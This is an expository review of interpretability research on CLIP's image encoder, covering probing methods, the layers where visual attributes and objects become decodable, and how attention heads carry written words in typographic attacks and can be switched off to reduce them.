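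TextSpan and SITH agree on some heads of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14. TextSpan describes head 7 of layer 22 with a winter wonderland, springtime blooms and autumn leaves, and SITH describes that head's strongest writing direction with "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". Head 11 of layer 21, whose descriptions include Arizona and Cyprus, has a direction for "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "southern california". SITH can thus separate several functions within one head. But the weights show only what a head can write, not how often it does so, which depends on the images and on where the head attends.

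Gentile and colleagues tested the labels by editing the weights. They set the singular values of directions with background-related labels to zero, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1%. They report 68.0% for removing whole heads chosen with TextSpan, and see the difference as an advantage of the finer method. However, they set those heads to zero, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues reached 72.9% by averaging them, so the two methods may be about equally good on this task.

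Other edits had much smaller effects. Strengthening directions related to the task and weakening the rest raised accuracy by 1.0 point on a dataset of flowers, 0.8 on textures and 0.3 on aircraft. Suppressing directions labelled with nudity or violence increased how often the model retrieved safe images for unsafe captions only from 29.3% to 29.5%.

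## Where objects and visual attributes become decodable in the image encoder

Gandelsman and colleagues labelled heads and neurons by the information they contribute to CLIP's image vector. A linear probe can also detect information that never reaches that vector, so researchers use probes to find the depth at which an encoder represents a colour, a shape or an object. The depth they find depends a good deal on how they build the probe.

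### What the probe reads

The image encoder holds at least 50 vectors per image at every layer, so a probe that predicts an image's single label can take the class token, a single patch token or the average of all patch tokens. This choice can determine the result in CLIP's early layers. Before the first layer, a probe on the class token can only perform at chance, as the lens does, but the average patch token is an almost linear function of the pixels, so a probe on it can tell a red picture from a green one.

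At the last layer, whether the class token or the patch average works better for probing depends on the model's training. *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026) compares the two on photographs of bird species. With DINOv2, the class token gave 89.49% accuracy and the patch average 68.55%. The patch average did better with BEiT, which learned to fill in masked parts of images.

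A class-token probe can also make information appear to become decodable later than it does. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, kept the class token of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels separate from the patches until the last of its twelve layers. The model still classified 78.61% of images correctly, compared with 84.20% normally. By layer 11 the patch tokens evidently held most of what the classifier needed, whether or not the class token had collected any of it. Layer-by-layer class-token probes of CLIP could likewise place information too late.

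*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes eight places within a layer where representations can be read: the outputs of the two layer normalisations, the output of the attention block, the residual stream after each of the two additions, and the three steps of the MLP block (first matrix, nonlinear function, second matrix). Most studies use the residual stream at the end of the layer. Colour information from layer 1 can stay readable in the residual stream long after later blocks stop adding anything about colour, whereas the output of the MLP's second matrix contains only what one block adds.

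### Fitting and testing the probe

To keep a probe from fitting accidents of the training images, researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to the cross-entropy:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log p(y_i\mid h_i)+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state of image $i$, $y_i$ is its label, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Using one value of $\lambda$ for all layers often makes comparisons between them unfair. Suppose the states at layer 10 are ten times as long as those at layer 1. The probe at layer 10 then needs weights only a tenth as large to produce the same scores, so its penalty is a hundredth as large. This difference alone could make accuracy rise with depth.

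Rescaling the states removes most of the problem. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) scale every state to length 1, while Odonnat and colleagues standardise each entry. Ciernik and colleagues also hold out 20% of the training images to choose the penalty from seven values between 0.000001 and 1. The test images must not influence the choice of penalty or best layer.

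Training and test data have to be split by photograph. ViT-B/32 produces 49 patch tokens per image, and if 40 of them are in the training set and nine in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the photograph. Duplicate photographs cause the same problem. Accuracy is also misleading for rare properties. If only 10% of the images contain a stem, a probe that always predicts "no stem" is 90% accurate. Precision and recall show the problem, as does balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on images with a stem and the accuracy on images without one, which is 50% for this probe.

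### Control tasks and baselines

Even a well-fitted probe may be accurate simply because it has many parameters. A yes-or-no probe on the class token of ViT-B/32 has 768 weights and one offset. Requiring it to output exactly +1 or −1 for each of 769 training images gives 769 linear equations in 769 unknowns. These have a solution for any labels, as long as no hyperplane contains all 769 class-token vectors. Perfect accuracy on up to 769 training images is therefore no evidence that the encoder represents the property being probed. With twice as many images, 1,538, a hyperplane can still separate half of all possible labellings.

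Testing on held-out images can detect this kind of memorising if every image has its own random label, since accuracy on new images then stays at chance, but it can't detect a probe that memorises labels for groups of images. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this second kind of memorising in probes on language models. Their control task assigns each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can predict the label of a word in a new sentence only by recognising the word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

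If one probe reaches 85% accuracy on the real task and 70% on random labels, and another reaches 80% and 20%, their selectivities are 15 and 60 points. The second probe's result is stronger evidence, because the first probe can learn almost any assignment of labels and would probably have scored well on any task.

For images, the groups could be kinds of object. If the real task is to tell round fruit from long fruit, the control task assigns "round" or "long" to each kind of fruit at random, so all lemons might count as long and all bananas as round. The control task gets easier with depth, as the encoder separates the kinds of fruit better. If accuracy rises from 70% at layer 4 to 90% at layer 10 and control accuracy rises from 30% to 60%, selectivity falls from 40 points to 30 even though the property has become easier to read. Researchers should therefore plot both accuracies.

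Two further baselines show how much of the accuracy comes from the input. The first trains the same probe on the picture's pixels. Shrinking the picture to 16 by 16 pixels with three colour values each gives 768 numbers, as many as a hidden state of ViT-B/32, so the two probes are the same size. The second trains the probe on a network of the same design with random weights. This baseline is needed because the untrained layers of Alain and Bengio's digit network already removed three quarters of the probe's errors. Only accuracy above both baselines can count as something the encoder learned.

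### Three meanings of "emerges"

Papers often report that a property "emerges" at some layer, but the word can have three different meanings. In a hypothetical example, an encoder has twelve layers and a probe distinguishes ten categories. Chance accuracy is 10%, and a probe on the pixels reaches 24%.

| After layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
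| Trained encoder (%) | 22 | 25 | 33 | 39 | 46 | 62 | 72 | 79 | 84 | 87 | 86 | 83 |
| Untrained encoder (%) | 21 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 23 | 23 | 23 |

The layer at which the categories emerge depends on what "emerges" means. Accuracy first exceeds the pixel baseline by more than the standard error at layer 3 (relative depth 0.25), rises most steeply at layer 6 (0.5), where it jumps by 16 points, and peaks at layer 10 (0.83). It is already above chance at layer 1, but there the trained encoder does no better than the pixels. At layer 2 the encoder leads by one point, which is less than the standard error of 1.4 points for 1,000 test images.

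Which definition to use depends on the purpose. The first is useful for finding where information is already available, the second for finding the layers that do most to make it readable, and the highest accuracy for choosing features for a classifier. They also differ in stability. In the table, layers 10 and 11 are one point apart, so another test set could easily reverse their order, but the jump at layer 6 would still appear.

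### Colour, shape and objects in CLIP

In CLIP, colour is decodable at practically every layer, while shape seems to become decodable later. The most direct evidence for this contrast comes from an exploratory project that trained probes on CLIP's residual stream, using about 2,600 photographs of 36 kinds of fruit and vegetables, and tested them on 336 others. Two annotators labelled the colours, shapes and backgrounds in each photograph, and the experimenters removed duplicates and fitted a separate logistic regression for each property at each layer. The probes for "red" and "yellow" had almost the same precision and recall at all layers, while those for "stem" and "sphere" improved in the later ones.

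The result for colour is unsurprising, because the pixels already contain colour in a nearly linear form. A probe on raw pixels might do just as well, but the project doesn't report a pixel baseline, an untrained network or a control task. The result for "sphere" has a more serious problem, because tomatoes are nearly always round and bananas never are, so a probe could answer correctly by recognising the kind of fruit. With only 36 kinds and 768 dimensions, a probe could learn any assignment of shapes to kinds from a layer that separates the kinds well. The late rise may therefore reflect CLIP recognising tomatoes late rather than anything about roundness. The experimenters were not fully confident in their probes, and suspected that the labels might explain why "sphere" appeared late.

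A second experiment from the same project also suggests this. The experimenters made small, successive changes to a photograph of a lemon until a CLIP-based classifier labeled it a tomato. At layer 11, the "ovaloid" probe's score fell and the "sphere" probe's score rose, but at layers 0 and 6 the "sphere" score did not change. The lemon in the picture was still as oval as before, so the layer-11 "sphere" probe followed the classifier's category rather than the visible outline, although the changes to the image could also have disturbed a genuine representation of shape.

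Testing a shape probe on something other than fruit would help to settle this, and other attributes suggest that it might do much worse there. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, looked for directions that stand for a change of attribute, such as from two to three or from clean to dirty. Within one type of picture, they paired similar images that differed in the attribute and measured the cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference of the other pairs. They then compared pairs from one type of picture with the average difference from another. In the last layer of a CLIP model they found the following values:

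| Change | Types of picture | Cosine within a type | Cosine between types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two to three | Dots, fingers, handwritten digits, spheres | 0.51 to 0.74 | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| Clean to dirty | Carpets, kitchens, pools, rooms | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.09 to 0.25 |

Most of the values between types are still higher than for random pairs of images, so CLIP's representations of a dirty carpet and a dirty kitchen do share something. But the shared part is only a small part of what separates clean carpets from dirty ones, and a probe trained only on carpets need not rely on it. Testing the probe on held-out carpets would not show whether it works on other types. Across 46 vision encoders of various kinds, Sonthalia and colleagues detected a shared direction for "ancient to modern" in 81.7% of the comparisons between types, and for "dry to wet" in only 18.3%.

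Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, studied the order in which colours and objects appear across layers by labelling individual neurons, without training probes. They examined 768 neurons, the outputs of the MLP block, in each of the twelve layers of a CLIP image encoder. For each neuron, the automatic method CLIP-Dissect found which of 113,305 pictures activated it most and chose the best-fitting label from 20,000 common English words. The researchers kept the labels that scored above their layer's average, about 309 per layer, and sorted them into categories. Colours were the most common category in layer 1 and had almost disappeared by layer 12. Textures and materials appeared mainly in the early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. In late layers, about a quarter of these labels described activities such as golf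 or cooking, which Dorszewski and colleagues connect with the captions CLIP learned from.

This finding is compatible with the fruit probes, which could read colour at every layer, because the two studies measure different things. Dorszewski and colleagues count the neurons that respond most strongly to colours, but a probe needs only one usable direction, which may be spread over hundreds of neurons. Their study also measures what each MLP block adds, whereas the fruit probes read the residual stream, where colour information from early layers can persist. CLIP's late blocks can therefore add little about colour while colour remains easy to read. The neuron labels are also biased, because CLIP-Dissect uses a complete CLIP model to match pictures with words. A neuron for diagonal edges would probably get a poor label or be excluded, since few common words describe what it responds to.

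For objects, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, measured the space that a concept occupies. They used 1,000 concepts from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have drawn and named boxes around things. From 50 photographs of a concept they computed the mean direction of the vectors, the narrowest cone around this direction that contains all 50, and the range of vector lengths. Then they counted how many new photographs fell inside this region. If $\rho^+$ is the proportion for photographs that show the concept and $\rho^-$ the proportion for those that do not, their separation score is

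$$\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^+ + \rho^-}$$

A score of 0.5 means that photographs with and without the concept fall inside the region equally often. In several of the visual encoders tested, the score rose markedly towards the last layers, but its average over all layers and concepts was only 0.551 for CLIP's ViT-B/32 and 0.533 for ViT-L/14. About 94% of new photographs of a concept fell inside its region, so an average of 0.551 means that roughly 77% of photographs without the concept did too.

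A probe may still succeed where these scores are low. The cone has to include the least typical of the 50 photographs and takes no account of photographs without the concept, while a probe learns from photographs with and without it. At layer 12 of ViT-B/32, for example, the vectors for "stripes" form two clusters, and a cone around both also covers the space between them. The late rise is better read as a sign of tighter clustering among photographs of the same thing. When Tang and colleagues trained a CLIP model from scratch, the average cone in the final block narrowed from a cosine distance of about 0.61 to 0.28 during training, while the cones in blocks 2 to 8 widened. The choice of token also affects the score. For the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA-1.5, the average was 0.530 with the class token and 0.506 with patch tokens.

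Presta and colleagues attached trained exits to ViT-B/32 and could decode image classes before this late tightening. On CIFAR-10, the exits' accuracy was already well above chance after layer 2, rose most between layers 4 and 6, and stopped improving at layer 10. The paper gives no pixel baseline, so part of the early accuracy may come from simple colour cues such as blue sky behind aeroplanes. The rise in the middle layers is compatible with the later rise in Tang and colleagues' score, because a classifier can separate two groups long before each becomes compact.

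### The same questions in other vision transformers

The order from colours to objects does not depend on captions. Dorszewski and colleagues also found it in three other encoders with the same twelve-layer design: a supervised vision transformer, DINOv2, and a masked autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct hidden parts of images. CLIP still had the largest share of neurons for objects and machines in most layers, while DINOv2's share rose sharply in the last layer and the masked autoencoder had a larger share for textures. In the supervised model's first layer, 19 neurons were labelled "green", whereas in late layers a label seldom occurred more than twice.

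Ghiasi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by generating, for each feature, an image that activates it as strongly as possible. In a ViT-B/32, the images for features in early layers showed edges and textures, while those for later layers showed parts of objects and then whole objects. Training on captions seems to change the late features more than the order in which features appear. In layer 10 of a CLIP-trained model, they found a feature that responds to images connected with death, even though the images share no shape or colour. They did not see such abstract features in models trained on images alone.

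Judging by Tang and colleagues' scores, some encoders become better organised than others. Qwen2-VL's image encoder, which supplies a language model with image features, had an average separation of 0.504, almost the same as the baseline.

### Why the best layer is often not the last

The probes that Alain and Bengio trained on ResNet-50 grew more accurate with depth almost to the last layer, but they tested the network on the task it had been trained for. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, which rarely specify a facial expression or the exact type of land in a satellite picture, so the training loss does little to preserve such details in the last layers.

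If a probe on CLIP's patch average loses accuracy at the last layer, the reason may also be just that CLIP doesn't use that layer's updates to the patch tokens. This explanation doesn't apply to encoders that pool their patch tokens at the end, but one of them shows the same pattern. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a contrastive encoder from Meta that learned good features for captioning, answering questions and locating objects in its intermediate layers rather than at its output. The paper uses two further methods, one of them for use with language models, to draw these features out, so the published benchmark scores for such uses don't measure what a linear probe could read from the frozen layers.

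*Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) attributes the weaker performance of deeper layers mainly to distribution shift, meaning that the test images differ from those the model was trained on. The evidence comes from probes on the class token of a supervised vision transformer with 86 million parameters. Earlier studies had linked strong intermediate layers to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts the next piece of its input.

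Odonnat and colleagues extended the comparison to 15 models, not including CLIP, and 18 datasets. In one experiment they trained a probe on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on versions with noise, blur, snow or altered contrast. As these corruptions became more severe, the best layer for probing moved earlier. The categories and training photographs stayed the same, so this is good evidence that distribution shift affects which layer is best.

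They also measured how much a probe's accuracy improves when it uses the best layer and the best place within it instead of the residual stream at the last layer. The table shows the last-layer probe's accuracy for the versions with 307 million parameters, with the possible gain in percentage points in brackets.

| Model | CIFAR-10 photographs | Sketches | Quickdraw doodles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 94.9% (+1.2) | 45.1% (+7.3) | 43.5% (+4.1) |
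| DINOv2 | 99.0% (+0.1) | 73.9% (+2.8) | 59.6% (+8.4) |
| DINOv3 | 98.8% (+0.1) | 77.4% (+1.4) | 61.0% (+7.0) |
| AIMv2 | 98.1% (+0.3) | 79.4% (+1.0) | 60.7% (+6.9) |

The gains tend to be larger on harder datasets (rank correlation 0.87), partly because a probe that is already 99.0% accurate can gain at most one point. The gains are also upper limits, because Odonnat and colleagues picked the best place to probe by its accuracy on the test images, and the highest of many noisy results is usually somewhat too high.

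Some of the gains don't require probing an earlier layer. For DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2, the whole gain on sketches could be obtained at the last layer by probing the output of the MLP's nonlinear function. That output was the best place to probe within a layer for 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, while the residual stream at the end of the layer was best for only 5.9%. *Layer by layer, module by module* also favours the nonlinear output when the distribution shift is large, but finds the normalised output of the attention block best when the shift is small.

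Size may account for some of this advantage. The nonlinear output is usually wider than the residual stream (3,072 numbers against 768 in a ViT-B/16), so a yes-or-no probe on it can fit any labels for 3,073 images instead of 769. The output of the MLP's first matrix is just as wide, but it doesn't work as a control because it is a linear function of 768 numbers, and a linear probe can extract no more from it than from those numbers. A fairer comparison would be to train the probe on the residual stream after expanding it to 3,072 numbers with a random matrix and applying the same nonlinear function.

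A probe could also use every layer, since different layers may suit different tasks. Ciernik and colleagues took the class token and the patch average from each layer, which gives 24 vectors for a twelve-layer encoder. A small attention module with a learned query weights the vectors, combines them and passes the result to a linear classifier. They tested nine encoders, including three CLIP models, on 20 datasets. The average gain over a linear probe on the last layer's class token was 5.54 points. The gains were most consistent for the CLIP models, and larger for ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 than for ViT-L/14.

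For 100 categories and 768-dimensional vectors, such a probe has about 4.8 million parameters, compared with 76,900 for a linear probe on the class token. To see what the extra layers contribute, we have to compare it with an attention module that reads only the last layer. The table gives the linear probe's balanced accuracy, averaged over the nine encoders, and the gains in points for three versions with attention.

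| Dataset | Linear probe, last class token | Class token and patch average, last layer | Class token and patch average, all layers | All tokens, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 93.98% | +0.12 | +0.29 | −0.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.45% | +0.87 | +3.33 | +1.73 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 93.89% | +1.82 | +4.37 | +3.38 |
| FER2013 (facial expressions) | 59.08% | +3.61 | +10.05 | +7.74 |
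| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 71.51% | +4.69 | +13.47 | +18.02 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 56.06% | +7.39 | +27.25 | +30.31 |

Attention over just the last layer's two summary vectors helps only a little, so most of the gain from using all layers comes from the earlier ones. The results across datasets are consistent with earlier layers mattering most for tasks unlike the original training. The last layer's class token is sufficient for pets, but for satellite images and facial expressions the attention module gives more weight to intermediate layers, especially their patch averages. Ciernik and colleagues also trained separate linear probes on each layer of four encoders, including CLIP's ViT-B/16. They report peaks at layers 6 to 8 for traffic signs and satellite images, a range that is not broken down by encoder.

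However, a peak at layer 6 does not prove that later layers have lost the information. For traffic signs and house numbers, the best result in the table comes from the last layer alone, when the probe can use all of that layer's patch tokens. These details are harder to read from the class token or the patch average. A small sign occupies only a few patches, and averaging mixes them with everything around it. A linear probe on the class token would work better for traffic signs at an earlier layer, even though layer 12 still encodes the signs.

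## When the image encoder recognises written words and links them to objects

If someone writes "banana" across a photograph of a dog, CLIP may classify the picture as a dog or as a banana. Such pictures let researchers study separately how the image encoder recognises an object, how it recognises a written word, and whether it connects the word with the object it names. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau found in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022) that the encoder can match a picture of a word with photographs of scenes that the word describes. It was also good at matching nonsense words, so it can evidently process letters that have no meaning. They also found projections of the vector space that isolate spelling or remove it.

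### Probes for the object and for the word

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied typographic attacks, in which someone adds a word to a picture to make a model misclassify it. They wrote the name of a wrong category at a random place on each picture in ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, so that every picture had one label for its object and another for its word. They then trained two linear probes, one for each label, on the class token at each layer of five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG.

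The object probe's accuracy rose gradually with depth. The word probe's accuracy was low in early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the encoder and exceeded 99% at the last layer in all five models. Both probes used the class token from the same pictures, so the choice of images doesn't explain the difference. As with other class-token probes, though, the patch tokens may represent the word in earlier layers. The task is also fairly easy, with 100 words in three fonts, and a probe could succeed using a word's overall shape rather than its individual letters.

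Hufe and colleagues also measured accuracy before and after each attention and MLP block. Attention blocks consistently raised it for both labels, while MLP blocks tended to lower it. They suggest that the MLP blocks compress or discard information. To support this, they measured intrinsic dimensionality, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the class token's states. In ViT-B this number mostly rose after attention blocks and fell after MLP blocks, especially in layers 3 to 7. But in layers 9 and 11 it rose after the MLP block, and in layer 11 it fell sharply after the attention block.

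This number can fall even when no information is lost. Suppose the states vary equally in ten directions, each with a variance of 1. Nine directions explain only 90% of the variance, so the dimensionality is ten. If an MLP block adds a new direction with a variance of 200, that direction alone explains 200/210, or 95.2%, of the variance. The dimensionality then falls to one, although the original ten directions are unchanged. The drop in probe accuracy is better evidence that an MLP block makes the word harder to read, but it too concerns only linear readouts.

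### The attention score

If attention blocks bring the word to the class token, some heads should attend to the writing. To find them, Hufe and colleagues added text at the bottom centre of 10,000 photographs that contained little writing of their own. They scored head $i$ in layer $\ell$ by

$$T_{i,\ell}=\sum_x \frac{\sum_{t\in M}a_t(x)}{\sum_t a_t(x)}$$

where $a_t(x)$ is the attention weight from the class token to patch $t$ in photograph $x$, and $M$ is the set of patches that contain the text. Each photograph contributes the share of the head's patch attention that falls on the writing. In a grid of 14 by 14 patches, a head that spread its attention evenly would give two full rows of text a share of 2/14, or 0.14.

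A few heads in ViT-B scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all in the second half of the encoder. The word probe's accuracy rose steeply only after the layers that contain these heads.

Because the text was always at the bottom, a head that simply prefers the bottom of a picture would also score high. There is evidence that the highest-scoring head in ViT-B, head 5 of layer 6, does more than that. Hufe and colleagues measured how its attention was split between the patches and the class token. The patches received more attention in pictures with an added word. In a random pair of one picture with an added word and one without, this measure was higher for the picture with the word 88.7% of the time. The original ImageNet-100 pictures formed two groups, and the group with more patch attention contained watermarks and copyright tags. The head seems to collect information from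 the patches mainly when they contain writing.

### Switching off heads

The probe results don't show whether CLIP uses the word when it classifies a picture. To test this, Hufe and colleagues set the output of selected heads to zero at the class token but not at the patch tokens. They tried the heads in order of attention score and selected a head if switching it off improved object recognition in pictures with misleading words. They stopped when accuracy on clean pictures would have fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row brought no improvement.

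The table compares the results with those of a method that finds the writing with text-recognition software and blurs it. The last two columns come from a separate test in which CLIP was given a picture of a word and had to choose the right word from a short list.

| Model | Heads switched off | Object accuracy with misleading word | Same, heads off | Same, word blurred | Word accuracy | Same, heads off |
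|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 63.5% | 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 65.1% | 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 74.8% | 54.5% |

*Dyslexify* gives 29 of ViT-L's heads as 10.1% of a total of 288, which assumes 12 heads per layer. ViT-L has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 in total, so the share is 7.6%.

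Blurring roughly shows how well each model would do if it could not read the word. In ViT-B, switching off eight heads recovers 19.9 of the 21.6 points that blurring recovers, so these heads account for most of the attack's effect. In ViT-G, switching off 29 heads recovers 22.1 of 32.9 points, so the word must still influence the answer by other routes.

Accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 pictures changed by less than 0.7 points in every model, but the search guaranteed that any loss on this dataset would be small. Photographs of food and aircraft are a better test because the search did not use them. The largest losses on these photographs were 1.17 and 1.74 points, both in ViT-L.

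These interventions show that CLIP's own answers depend on information that the heads bring to the class token, which the probes could not show. The heads are not the only source of that information, since ViT-H still chose the right word for 51% of the word pictures with those 24 heads turned off. Training a new word probe with the heads off would show how much of the word can still be linearly decoded from the class token.

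Setting a head's output to zero can also disturb later layers in ways unrelated to writing, so Hufe and colleagues tried a gentler intervention on the same heads. They set the class token's attention to itself to a chosen value $\alpha$ and rescaled its attention to the patches so that the weights still summed to 1. For example, if the class token gives 0.6 to itself and 0.1 and 0.3 to two patches, setting $\alpha=0.4$ changes the patch weights to 0.15 and 0.45. Raising $\alpha$ weakened the attack and lowering it strengthened the attack. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce these opposite effects.

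Similar heads affect a medical model built on ViT-L that classifies skin lesions. In one set of lesion pictures, misleading text lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the heads raised it to 81.4%. The word probes did better in a related model for X-rays. Hufe and colleagues suggest this is because X-rays often carry markers such as "R", so the training data may affect how well probes can detect words.

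### Locating heads without labels

Hufe and colleagues needed labelled pictures to choose attention heads. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* instead trains a small network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, for each head to split the head's output into features. Together, these networks predict what the attention block adds to the residual stream. The study then uses the features to score each head in two ways.

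The Clarity Score is the average cosine similarity between the final CLIP vectors of the pictures that activate a feature most strongly. Features for writing tend to score low because they respond to product labels, posters and watermarks on otherwise unrelated pictures, whereas a feature for ducks responds to pictures that resemble each other. Two example features for writing in layer 10 of ViT-B/16 score 0.23 and 0.27, compared with 0.70 and 0.72 for two object features. Heads with low average scores are therefore likely to carry information about writing. Computing the score requires no labels or added text.

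The text attribution score uses pictures with text added along one edge. It measures how much a feature would grow if the head attended more to each patch, and compares the patches that contain text with the rest. This avoids a weakness of the attention score, since a head can attend strongly to a patch without passing on anything about the writing in it.

The researchers then made the class token attend only to itself in the chosen heads. They tested object recognition on three collections of pictures with misleading words. In two of the collections, most of the words were on handwritten notes. The accuracies below are averages over five OpenCLIP models.

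| Heads chosen by | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Text attribution score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

The label-free scores do at least as well on average, but the advantage is uneven. On ViT-L/14, Dyslexify's heads gave 79.6% on PAINT, compared with 67.3% for the Clarity Score's heads. PAINT has only 110 pictures, so differences of a few points mean little. Hufe and colleagues report averages of 70.7% on Disentangling and 72.2% on PAINT for Dyslexify, which are somewhat better than those in this rerun.

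For comparison, the researchers drew 20 random sets of heads for each model, from the same late layers and of the same size as the set chosen by Clarity Score. On pictures with added text, the average random set never improved accuracy by more than 7.9 points and lowered it in three of the five models, while the heads with low Clarity Scores improved it by 12.8 to 23.3 points. The choice of heads clearly matters on average, but in ViT-bigG the best random set came within 0.2 points of the low-scoring heads.

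The label-free method chooses heads only from the last fifth of the layers, so it cannot choose head 5 of layer 6 in ViT-B, which has the highest attention score in Dyslexify. Evidently, two different selections of heads can block much of the same effect, probably because information about a word passes through several heads before reaching the output.

A head that carries information about writing does not necessarily distinguish one word from another. When the researchers replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes, the text attribution score ranked the heads in a similar order (rank correlation 0.978 in ViT-B/16 and 0.794 in ViT-H/14). The score therefore detects sensitivity to script, legible or not. In ViT-B/16, rankings based on borders without letters predicted the heads' effects about as well as rankings based on real words, so some of the selected heads may respond to the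 edges of a picture in general.

The Clarity Score failed when the researchers wrote words from a set of only five on the pictures used for scoring. Its correlation with the heads' measured effects in ViT-B/16 fell from 0.611 to 0.166. CLIP places pictures with the same written word close together, so features for writing looked like features for a single kind of object. The correlation stayed at 0.592 when the researchers used vectors from DINOv2 instead of CLIP's. CLIP's final image vectors evidently represent which word is present, as the word probes also showed.

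### Transfer between photographs and pictures of words

A successful attack shows some connection between words and objects at CLIP's output, because the written word "banana" moves the image vector towards the text vector that photographs of bananas also match. To find where in the encoder this connection forms, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, trained a probe to recognise objects in photographs and tested it on pictures of the objects' names. They also trained on the names and tested on photographs, then averaged the two accuracies.

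Karki and colleagues compared three vision transformers of about one billion parameters. One was a CLIP ViT-H/14, and the others were a DINO model and a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learned from images without captions. They used photographs from 143 Caltech-256 categories, with 50 per category, and from all 1,000 ImageNet categories. They also rendered each category's name as an image, varying the font, size and background. At each layer, they extracted the class token and the patch average.

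A probe trained on photographs can transfer to words only if the two share a direction that separates the categories. Separate probes can succeed on photographs and on words without such a direction. Suppose a state has two numbers. The first is 1 for a photograph of a horse, −1 for a photograph of a goose, and 0 for either word. The second is 1 for the word "horse", −1 for the word "goose", and 0 for either photograph. A probe trained on photographs uses only the first number, so it cannot distinguish the two words.

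The tasks have different numbers of categories, so Karki and colleagues convert each accuracy into a percentage accuracy gain:

$$\mathrm{PAG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{base}}}{100-\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{base}}}$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{base}}$ is chance accuracy. With 143 categories, chance is 0.7%, so an accuracy of 50% gives a gain of 49.3/99.3, or 0.50. With four categories, chance is 25%, and the same accuracy gives 25/75, or 0.33. A gain of 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect score.

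In CLIP, recognition of photographs improved steeply from a relative depth of 0.4 and recognition of words from 0.6, while transfer between the two began to rise noticeably only after 0.9. In a 32-layer encoder, these depths are about layers 13, 19 and 29. The order was the same with the ImageNet categories. Matching photographs to pictures of words by cosine similarity, which requires no trained probe, also worked well only in the deepest layers. The rise in word recognition at 0.6 agrees with the sharp rise that Hufe and colleagues found in the second half of the encoder, although they used words on top of photographs and the words here appeared alone.

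DINO and MAE recognised both photographs and words well by a depth of 0.6 to 0.7, but transfer stayed close to chance at every layer. A model can therefore recognise both without linking them. However, the test might miss a weak link, because a general difference between photographs and pictures of words can bias the probe towards one category, much as the modality gap can bias the logit lens towards certain words. Subtracting the average state of each type of picture before the transfer would show whether this happens in DINO and MAE.

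Karki and colleagues suggest that CLIP has to develop both kinds of recognition before it can link them. The order of the layers fits this idea but doesn't establish it, because they did not disrupt either kind of recognition and measure the effect on transfer. A simpler possible explanation for the late link is that CLIP's loss compares only final vectors, so it can push a photograph of a horse and a sign with the word "horse" towards similar captions without requiring their earlier states to be similar. Karki and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues that found that about half of CLIP's training images contain text, and that most of those images have captions repeating it.

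A similar order appears during training. Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, found that models recognise the general content of images from early in training, but abruptly become able to read text much later. They learn to match images with rendered text more slowly still. This order may have a different cause from the order across layers, since every layer changes throughout training.

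### Does the late change reflect spelling or meaning?

Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, doubt that the encoder's representation of meaning improves much in later layers. They built a dataset of word pairs that either look different but share a meaning, or look alike but differ in meaning. In later layers, accuracy on meaning rose as intrinsic dimensionality fell, but they attribute most of the improvement to better separation of spellings. Meaning became clearly distinct only in the final block, which they describe in a plain-language summary as the model's last few layers. They argue that the encoder treats words as visual textures in the layers before that block.

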